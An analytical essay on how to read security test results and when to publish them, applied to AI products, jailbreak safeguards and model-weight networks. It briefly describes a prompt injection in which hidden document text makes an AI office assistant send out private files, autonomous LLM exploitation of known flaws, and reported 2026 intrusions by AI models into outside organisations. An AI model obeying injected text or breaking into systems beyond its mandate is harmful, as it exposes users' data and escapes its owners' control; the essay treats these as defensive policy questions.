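The clean report has reduced the chance of a serious flaw from 70 per cent to 48, a useful improvement but far from proof. This is an application of Bayes' rule, which shows how far new evidence should change an existing estimate. If p is the chance of a flaw before the test and d is the chance that the test finds it, the chance that remains after a clean result is:

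p × (1 − d) ÷ [p × (1 − d) + (1 − p)]

| Chance of a serious flaw before the test | Left after a clean result if the test finds 30% | If it finds 60% | If it finds 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 23% | 15% | 4% |
| 70% | 62% | 48% | 19% |
| 90% | 86% | 78% | 47% |

If a weak test finds no serious flaw, the estimated chance that the system has one hardly changes. Even after a very good test finds none, the chance is still about one in two if nearly every comparable system has a serious flaw, as may be true of a new kind of AI agent.

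Limiting the scope of a test lowers d, because a test cannot find flaws in parts that the testers never examined. NCC's review did not cover the AMD-based platform, so it should not change anyone's opinion of that platform. If half of the serious flaws lie outside the scope and the testers find 60 per cent of those inside it, d for the whole system is 30 per cent. In the example, a clean report then leaves a 62 per cent chance of a serious flaw.

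Further tests help if they are independent. In the example, two clean results from separate tests that each find 60 per cent of flaws lower the chance of a flaw from 70 to 27 per cent, and four lower it to about 6 per cent. But reviewers often look in the same places and share the same assumptions, and if they all miss the same flaws, later clean reviews add almost nothing to the first. Miller describes a flaw in the encryption of Venice, an AI service that passes users' requests to providers such as Phala. The key that encrypts the model's answer travelled outside the protected part of the message, so somebody with control of Venice's servers could have substituted their own key and read the answer. Four volunteer reviews of the same code since March 2026, including one by Miller himself, had missed this.

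Customers rarely know how often a firm's tests find serious flaws, but a company can estimate this by planting some flaws and counting how many the testers find. It can also have two teams examine the same system separately. Suppose one team finds 12 flaws, the other finds ten, and six appear on both lists. The first team found six of the second team's ten, which suggests that it finds about 60 per cent of all the flaws. The total would then be about 20 (12 ÷ 0.6), and since the teams found 16 between them, about four remain. This estimate of the total is usually too low, because both teams tend to find the easy flaws and miss the hard ones.

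### How selection distorts the record

The published reports are not a random sample of the tests that companies commission. A company decides which system to test, sets the scope and usually decides whether to publish the result. Google had good reason to publish a review of a service it markets as private. It has less reason to publish a test of an old internal system, even though an intruder might attack that system first.

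A clean report can be much weaker evidence of security when the company chooses which result to publish. Suppose a company pays for three independent tests and shows customers only the best result. If its system has a serious flaw and each test has a 60 per cent chance of finding it, the chance that at least one test misses it is 78 per cent (1 − 0.6³). In the earlier example, a clean report chosen this way leaves a 65 per cent chance of a serious flaw, compared with 48 per cent if the company had tested once and promised in advance to publish the result. Readers can't tell the two reports apart unless the company says how many tests it commissioned.

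A long list of findings is ambiguous for a different reason. Its length depends on the quality of the test as well as the quality of the system. Suppose testers find eight of the ten serious flaws in one system and one of the six in another, and both companies fix everything found. The first company's report looks eight times as bad, but its system has two serious flaws left and the other has five. A company that punishes its engineers for a long list therefore gives them a reason to want a worse test.

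Results from real audits are also hard to compare. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists 28 issues in WhatsApp's AI service, eight of them rated high severity, while NCC found 11 in Google's comparable service, none rated above medium. Google's service may be better built, but the firms used their own rating scales, agreed different scopes and may not have looked equally closely.

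Uninvited discoveries have the opposite bias. A researcher who finds DeepSeek's database open can publish the finding, while one who spends a week failing to get into another AI company usually publishes nothing. The public therefore hears about security failures without learning how many attempts it took to find them. Wiz's survey avoids part of this problem because it reports how many companies it examined as well as how many had leaked secrets. A count of discoveries alone would rise whenever more researchers started looking, even if the companies were becoming more secure.

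## Whether publishing results makes systems safer

A published test result makes a system safer only if someone acts on it, for instance by fixing the flaw or choosing a better product. Attackers can also use the result. Whether publishing does more good than harm depends mainly on how quickly the owner can fix the flaw and how likely attackers were to find it anyway.

### Who learns what

Suppose testers find that text hidden in a shared document makes an AI office assistant send out private files. If they publish this, some attackers will learn a method they didn't know. The assistant's maker will come under pressure to fix the flaw, and makers of similar assistants can check their own products for it. Customers and regulators can compare the maker with its rivals. Publication may also affect the next test, because a company embarrassed this year could hire less capable testers next year,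 or none.

Counting the days on which attackers know about an unfixed flaw is one way to compare how much publishing helps attackers with how much it pressures the owner to fix the flaw. In an invented example, attackers have a 10 per cent chance of knowing about the flaw if nobody publishes it.

| Policy | Days the flaw stays open | Chance that attackers know | Expected days of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
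| Keep it secret | 200 | 10% | 20 |
| Publish at once | 30 | 100% | 30 |
| Tell the owner, who fixes it before a 90-day deadline | 90 | 10% | 9 |

In this example, publishing immediately would be better than secrecy only if the owner then fixed the flaw within 20 days. But if there were a 50 per cent chance that attackers already knew about the flaw, secrecy would lead to 100 days of exposure and the deadline to 45, so immediate publication would be the best policy. If the owner can't fix the flaw, a deadline only delays the day when every attacker knows about it.

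This calculation leaves out publication's benefits to other companies and to customers, and the risk that it leads to gentler tests.

### When disclosure helps

*A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (Swire, 2004) starts from the conflict between the programmers' slogan "there is no security through obscurity" and the wartime poster slogan "loose lips sink ships." Swire, a legal scholar, asks how much a disclosure would help attackers and, separately, how much it would help defenders. Rating each as low or high gives four cases, and the table adds examples from AI.

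| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain: a jailbreak that has circulated on forums for months | Open source: a common coding error that the company has already repaired |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military: a map of the route to one company's model weights | Information sharing: a new attack that works on several companies' agents |

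Disclosure clearly improves security in the open-source case and clearly harms it in the military case. In the information-sharing case, the best policy is to tell defenders but not attackers, if possible.

Swire also explains that a hidden defence is much more useful against an enemy who attacks once than against one who can easily probe it many times. A chatbot's filters are easy to probe because anyone can send thousands of prompts, although account bans make this harder. An intruder who probes the network around the model weights risks discovery each time, so a published description of that network would spare them much of that risk.

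He concludes that disclosure helps most when a system has many outside users and nobody can inform only the well-meaning ones or order them to install a fix. A company's own security team is in the opposite position, because its manager knows who the defenders are and can tell them what to do.

### Why AI may favour attackers more than software does

Disclosure works unusually well for software flaws because the owner can often write a fix within weeks, and the fix removes the flaw completely and spreads automatically over the internet. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, warn against assuming that disclosure works as well for AI. They describe a researcher with a background in computer security who published how to work out a building's master key from any of its ordinary keys. The only complete remedy was to replace locks all over the world,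 and locksmiths accused him of irresponsibility.

The paper grew out of a dispute over GPT-2, an OpenAI language model. In 2019 OpenAI delayed releasing the larger versions for fear that people would mass-produce fake news with them, and described this as an experiment in responsible disclosure, a term from computer security. Its critics used arguments from the same field to demand immediate release. Shevlane and Dafoe reply that whether publication helps defenders depends on several facts about the case:

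- whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway, and whether defenders would have
- whether attackers can use it without much further skill or money
- how many people will work on a defence once they know
- whether an effective defence exists, and how hard it is to spread

"The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge" tentatively concludes that publishing AI research would do security more harm than good in a significant fraction of cases. This is mainly because AI misuse often exploits social habits, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone, which are on average harder to change than software.

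That reason doesn't apply well to penetration tests, because the paper is about research that people could misuse, not flaws in a company's systems. It is more useful here to ask whether a defence exists and can spread. Prompt injection is hard to defend against because the weakness comes from the basic design of language models. But if the model runs on the developer's own servers, a defence can spread easily, since one change protects every user. A jailbreak of a model that people have downloaded is hard to defend against, and any defence is hard to spread.

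The paper also argues that publication most helps attackers in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it. A general idea mainly helps experts, while ready-made code helps beginners. This supports leaving out the exploit steps, though doing so protects less if a beginner can ask an AI model to work them out.

Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers to ignore the arguments that someone else will soon publish the same thing or that most of it is already in print, and to ask instead what rule the whole field should follow. That is sensible for a new discovery, since otherwise every researcher could justify publishing by saying that someone else would. But it seems too strict for a jailbreak that anyone can already find with a search engine.

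### Does publicity bring faster repairs?

The best-known evidence that publishing results makes systems safer comes from Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang, who studied how quickly software vendors released fixes in the early 2000s. They found that vendors were nearly two and a half times as likely to release a fix on any given day after a flaw became public as before.

Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016), a blog post, reanalyses existing data on how quickly vendors fix flaws. In the raw figures, flaws that were public from the start stayed open longer than those reported privately. The post suggests this is because people tend to report the most dangerous flaws privately and vendors fix those first. After adjusting for severity and other factors, it concludes that privately reported flaws took about 35 per cent longer to fix than public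 ones.

But the post's interpretation of its model seems wrong. The model estimates the rate at which fixes arrive, so a positive number means a faster fix. If the post describes its data correctly, the result implies that vendors fixed privately reported flaws sooner. The model also explains little of the variation, as the post acknowledges. Publicity probably hurries vendors who would otherwise delay, but this reanalysis doesn't confirm it.

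Customers who have to install a fix may respond differently from the vendors who write it. Kenna Security's *Responsible Exposure?* examined 473 flaws that attackers had exploited. When someone published working attack code before the fix existed, attackers gained an average head start of 47 days. Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* adds that security teams also took longer to deal with these flaws after the fix came out. Kenna has a commercial interest here because it sells tools for deciding what to patch, and flaws whose attack code comes first may simply be harder to fix. Even so, the result counts against the expectation that early publication makes everyone act faster.

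### Does publicity bring more attacks?

Sam Ransbotham and Sabyasachi Mitra have the largest data set on this question, of 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms. They compared flaws announced to everyone at once with flaws first reported privately to a vendor or intermediary. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015) reports that after immediate disclosure, attacks began sooner and reached more of the firms, but the total number of attacks was about the same. *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume* (Ransbotham and Mitra, 2013) had earlier reported a slight fall in the total.

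The total can stay the same because the attacks also end sooner. In an article for LSE, the two researchers suggest that defenders adopt countermeasures faster and attackers then move on to other flaws. They don't think their results show that private disclosure is better. Still, a firm that patches slowly would suffer from the early attacks and benefit little from their ending sooner, and the researchers warn that less sophisticated groups may bear more of the harm.

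These results are based on alerts, which show that someone attempted an attack but not whether it succeeded. Detection systems may also fail to recognise attacks on flaws that nobody has described, so the figures may miss some attacks on secret flaws and make secrecy look safer than it is.

Releasing a patch can also alert attackers to a flaw. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang found in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?* (2006) that when a vendor patched a flaw that nobody had publicised, attacks jumped and then gradually declined. Presumably attackers studied the patch to see what it changed. Patching a flaw that was already public reduced attacks.

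The jump matters because people install patches slowly. *The Attack of the Clones* found that when attack code for a flaw appeared, typically no more than 14 per cent of vulnerable computers had the fix. Publishing after a fix is therefore much safer when the company fixes its own servers than when its customers must install an update.

### Whether finding flaws uses them up

If a system has an almost endless supply of flaws, fixing one hardly reduces an attacker's choices, and publishing it mostly draws attention to systems that lack the fix. If the supply is limited, each fix leaves fewer flaws to find. Eric Rescorla, an early sceptic, found no convincing decline in the rate of new flaw reports for three operating systems.

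In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter (2006) tested whether the supply of undiscovered flaws shrinks as people find and report them. They studied OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers have long put security first, and traced 140 flaws reported over seven and a half years back to the versions that introduced them. Of these, 87 were already there when the study began. People found 55 of those old flaws during the first seven versions and 32 during the last eight, so the supply was shrinking, but slowly. Half of the old flaws lasted at least 2.6 years.

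The study couldn't measure how hard people were looking for vulnerabilities, so a fall in reports might mean that researchers had lost interest. However, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD record to 22 years and added nine years of the Firefox browser. They too concluded that security had improved, in both OpenBSD and Firefox, although today's developers don't necessarily write safer code.

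OpenBSD became more secure partly because it changed slowly. At least 61 per cent of the code in the last version studied was already in the first. An AI agent that gains new tools every few months may acquire flaws as fast as testers remove them, so its owner shouldn't expect the same benefit from each repair.

### How often two people find the same flaw

The value of keeping a flaw secret depends on how likely attackers are to find it themselves. Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, looked for duplicate reports among more than 2,600 flaws in widely used software. Overall, 12.7 per cent had at least two independent finders, with rates ranging from 10.8 per cent for the Chrome browser to 21.9 per cent for Android. An older study of Microsoft flaws found a rate of just under 8 per cent.

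The first version of the paper gave higher figures. Herr and Schneier (2017) explain in *What You See Is What You Get* that they had counted repeat reports from the same person and duplicates that Google's automatic testing tools generated. They also withdrew a claim that their rates applied to flaws that US intelligence agencies keep secret.

Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND studied such secret flaws, which their finders had kept for use in attacks. According to CyberScoop, other people had found 0.87 per cent of a given stock after 90 days, 5.7 per cent after a year, and 40 per cent after 14 years. *Zero Days, Millions in damage*, from the security think tank BASIC, criticises the RAND report for a poor data set and flawed assumptions. RAND could detect a rediscovery only when it became public, so it missed any that a rival government kept secret.

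Both sets of figures could be right. Many researchers look for flaws in Chrome and Android to earn rewards, and they are likely to find the same easy ones, whereas people who stockpile flaws in secret want ones that others will miss. More than 60 per cent of rediscoveries in Chrome and Android happened within a month of the first report, perhaps partly because vendors fixed many of the flaws soon afterwards, leaving nothing to rediscover.

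For ordinary software, then, telling the owner first and waiting a few months before publishing seems fairly low-risk. Waiting is probably riskier for jailbreaks. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* says that some of the jailbreaks it used had parts that anyone could find in public forums and code repositories in about fifteen minutes.

### Four policies and the objections to them

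The case for full and immediate publication is strongest when the owner refuses to act and users can protect themselves. If an assistant leaks private files and its maker ignores the report, customers who know the details can disconnect their documents, and other researchers can check the claim. Publication also prevents a company from using a confidentiality agreement to hide a finding. But even if the most skilled attackers already knew of the flaw, publication helps the larger number who could use the attack but not discover it themselves. If a simple warning would let users protect themselves, there is little reason to publish the working attack as well.

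Publishing results after the flaws are fixed keeps most of these benefits and removes much of the danger. Customers can check that the company fixed what the testers found, and engineers elsewhere can learn from a real case. A company might stall repairs to postpone the bad news, so the delay needs a limit. A more serious problem is that one company's repair doesn't protect other companies whose products have the same flaw. Whoever finds the flaw therefore has to warn those companies before publishing, but some AI developers still have no proper channel for receiving jailbreak reports.

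A summary that pools several companies' test results without naming them makes it easier for companies to let testers in and be frank about what went wrong. It can also show that a weakness is common, which a report on one company can't do. But no single company's reputation is at stake, so the summary puts almost no pressure on the worst company in the group unless a regulator sees the individual results and can insist on repairs.

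The argument for confidential reports to a regulator is that they can put pressure on a system's owner without giving attackers information. A regulator that can delay a product launch or impose a fine has more influence over the owner than a critical newspaper article does. *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026) supports a related proposal in the US Congress, the FRONTIER Act, which would license independent organisations to check whether developers keep catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds. Freedman runs Fathom, a group that promotes this kind of oversight.

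Some argue that the public knows about the 2026 break-ins by AI models only because the companies chose to reveal them. This is fair for Anthropic, since two of the organisations its models entered hadn't noticed. It is less fair for OpenAI, because Hugging Face had found and disclosed the intrusion itself before OpenAI identified its agents as the cause. The general point still holds, because victims can't report intrusions they haven't noticed.

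Some evidence suggests that companies hide their most severe cyber-attacks. CLS Blue Sky Blog (2018), a Columbia Law School site, describes a study that separated attacks that firms disclosed voluntarily from attacks that firms hid and others later uncovered. Share prices fell significantly after the hidden attacks were revealed, which the researchers take as a sign that these attacks were more severe. But part of the fall may reflect investors punishing the concealment.

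A company may also cite security as its reason for secrecy when it is really protecting its sales. *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, Swire's second paper on disclosure, treats these as separate motives. A regulator who has read the full report can tell which motive applies, but a customer usually can't.

Regulators may lack skilled staff, grow too close to the companies, or leave an embarrassing report unpublished, as NIST did after its 2024 exercise. They also hold secrets that attackers may want to steal. A partial remedy is to require regulators to publish some facts on a fixed date, such as who was tested, what kind of attacker the test simulated, and how many serious findings remain unresolved.

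All four policies need safeguards against companies choosing easier tests. If the law makes companies publish every finding but lets them choose the tester and the scope, the cheapest way to get a good report is to buy a weak test. If the law covers only voluntary tests, some companies will stop commissioning them. A duty to publish therefore works best when companies are also required to test and someone else sets the minimum difficulty.

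### Three places where attack results are public

The Bank of England publishes a yearly summary of findings from its CBEST tests, without naming the firms. Successive summaries have described familiar weaknesses, including poor control of passwords and access rights, insecure settings, and slow detection of intruders. These repeated findings don't prove that the summaries are useless, because the firms tested differ from year to year and a summary wouldn't show that a bank had fixed its passwords after reading the previous one.

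The tested banks have to agree on repair plans with their supervisors whether or not the Bank publishes anything, so supervision is more likely than publication to be the cause of any improvements. Publication could mainly help banks that weren't tested. To measure this benefit, the Bank would have to compare similar firms that did and didn't act on the published advice.

CISA's red-team advisories give far more detail. The agency attacks an organisation's systems with permission, then publishes the route it took and advice for others, without naming the organisation. An advisory from February 2023 describes how its team moved through the network of a large critical infrastructure organisation across several sites. The defenders never noticed, even when the team tried to provoke a response, but a request for a second login factor kept the team out of one sensitive system.

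In July 2024 CISA described how its team had entered a federal agency through a known flaw in an unpatched web server and gone unnoticed for about five months. After the team told its contacts about the server, the agency took more than two weeks to install the available patch. CISA then worked directly with the agency's defenders to improve detection. In a third case, published that November, the team got in through a tool left behind by an earlier outside security assessment.

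These advisories give other defenders concrete things to check and do little harm to the organisations involved. But in the federal case, the clearest route to improvement was CISA's private work with the agency, which it could have done without publishing an advisory. It is hard to tell how many readers changed anything in response. Later advisories describe similar weaknesses, but they are weak evidence of whether publishing helped, because CISA was attacking different organisations.

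California's 2007 review of voting machines combined publication with legal power. Debra Bowen, the state's chief election official, hired teams led by University of California computer scientists to examine machines from Diebold, Hart InterCivic and Sequoia. Some testers read the source code, while others attacked the machines directly. They found serious flaws in all three systems. The state published the reports but kept the most dangerous details in confidential annexes.

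Manufacturers and some local officials objected that the testers had source code and more access than a real attacker would. This was a reasonable objection about how hard the attacks would be, though an election worker or an employee of the manufacturer might have similar access. About a week after the first reports came out, Bowen withdrew approval from the machines and restored it only under strict conditions. Each polling place could have only one Diebold or Sequoia touch screen, mainly for voters with disabilities, and officials had to count its votes by hand from the paper record.

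Bowen could have imposed the same conditions on the basis of a confidential report, but publication probably made her decision easier to defend and harder for a successor to reverse. It also let officials elsewhere read the reports. Ohio published its own review that December, with similarly serious findings, but Georgia kept using Diebold touch screens from the same family until a federal judge barred their use beyond 2019. Unlike California, Georgia had no official with the power to act who wanted to use the reports.

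The manufacturers also couldn't hire more lenient testers, because the state chose the testers and the products couldn't be used without its approval. A company that voluntarily publishes its own test faces neither constraint.

### What AI changes

Attackers used to need time and skill to turn a flaw's description into a working attack. Dark Reading's *Botnets Send Exploits Within Days to Weeks After Published PoC* describes decoy servers that recorded attacks on one flaw within six days after someone published sample attack code. That was fast by human standards, but a careful company could still patch in time.

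AI models can now do much of the work of turning a published flaw into an attack. In *LLM Agents Can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024), Fang, Bindu and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 15 known flaws. It exploited 87 per cent of them with the public description and 7 per cent without it. The sample is small and the model is old, but the gap shows how much a description can help. In *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (2025), Ullah and colleagues used a group of AI agents to rebuild vulnerable software from catalogue entries and attack it. The agents succeeded with 428 of 841 flaws, at an average cost of $2.77 per flaw attempted.

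*Closing the AI Security Gap* gives 10 hours as the time from discovering a flaw, not publishing it, to confirming an attack, and one confirmed attack doesn't amount to widespread break-ins. Even so, the fastest of Cobalt's customers take about ten days to close a high-risk finding. If an attacker needs less than a day, publishing the details before the repair is much riskier than it was when Ransbotham and Mitra collected their data.

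AI also makes secrecy less valuable, because attackers are more likely to find the flaw themselves, as OpenAI's models did with the package software in July 2026. In the invented example, if the chance that attackers know about the flaw rises from 10 to 40 per cent, the expected exposure under secrecy rises from 20 days to 80. Immediate publication is then better than secrecy unless the repair takes longer than 80 days. The deadline results in 36 days of expected exposure, slightly more than immediate publication, but a company that can repair the flaw within 30 days of a public announcement could presumably do so after a private one. Faster attacks and easier discovery are both reasons to set short deadlines.

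Fixing a flaw without announcing it also offers less protection, because an attacker can ask a model to compare the old and new versions of a program and identify what changed. For software that customers install, hiding the reason for an update may therefore make them slower to install it while doing little to slow attackers. This doesn't apply to changes on the developer's own servers, which outsiders can't examine.

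Finding flaws faster also gives defenders more of them to handle. Mitra and Ransbotham found that immediate disclosure did more harm in periods when many other flaws were coming out, possibly because attackers took advantage of overworked security teams. If AI tools keep finding flaws at a high rate, defenders may face that many every month.

The two strongest objections to publishing details both apply to flaws in a model's behaviour. Developers often can't fully repair these flaws, so an attack published "after the fix" may still work, only less reliably. Attack methods also carry over from one model to another. In the Gray Swan competition, the attacks that beat the most resistant model often worked on the others too. The company with the best safeguards could therefore publish an attack that no longer harms its own users but still works well on its rivals' models.

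### Products, safeguards and model weights

For a product such as an office assistant, the evidence favours publishing the results soon after the developer fixes the flaw. Many outsiders use the product, the developer can usually change it centrally, and customers can switch supplier or limit what the assistant may do. A useful report describes the harm, how often the attack succeeded and the result of the retest. Where customers run the software themselves, the developer should release the update first and give them a short time to install it before publishing. If the underlying weakness remains, as it often does with prompt injection, the report should warn customers not to rely on the fix alone.

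Tests of safeguards against weapons or hacking advice produce useful comparisons between models, but also prompts that are dangerous to publish. FAR.AI published how cheaply an attacker could defeat each model's safeguards, but not all of the attacks. It also says that every weakness it found belongs to a known class with known defences, so even the lowest-ranked developers have defences they can try. The ranking tells attackers which model to try first, but they can learn that from a few hours of trial and error, whereas a government buyer may have no other way to know. FAR.AI suggests that governments could make its minimum standard a condition of purchase, so a poor result could lose a developer sales. Testers should send the prompts to the affected developers and leave them out of the public version for as long as they work on any capable model.

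The network that holds model weights is closest to Swire's military case. It has one owner, few outsiders can help defend it, and its most dangerous attackers are patient enough to use small details. A report that an engineer's account could reach the weights through a particular backup server would help a spy long after the company closed that route, because it would show how the company arranges its systems. The full findings should therefore go to a regulator or another body with the skill to judge them and the authority to require repairs.

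After a company repairs the network that stores its model weights, it can still safely publish some facts about the test, including the type of attacker the testers imitated, whether they reached the weights, whether the defenders noticed, and whether a second team confirmed the fix. Customers can do little with this information, because a company with an excellent product may guard its weights badly. A thief might also use a stolen model to harm people who were never customers and so can't protect themselves by choosing another supplier. They depend on a regulator who sees the result and can force the company to act.
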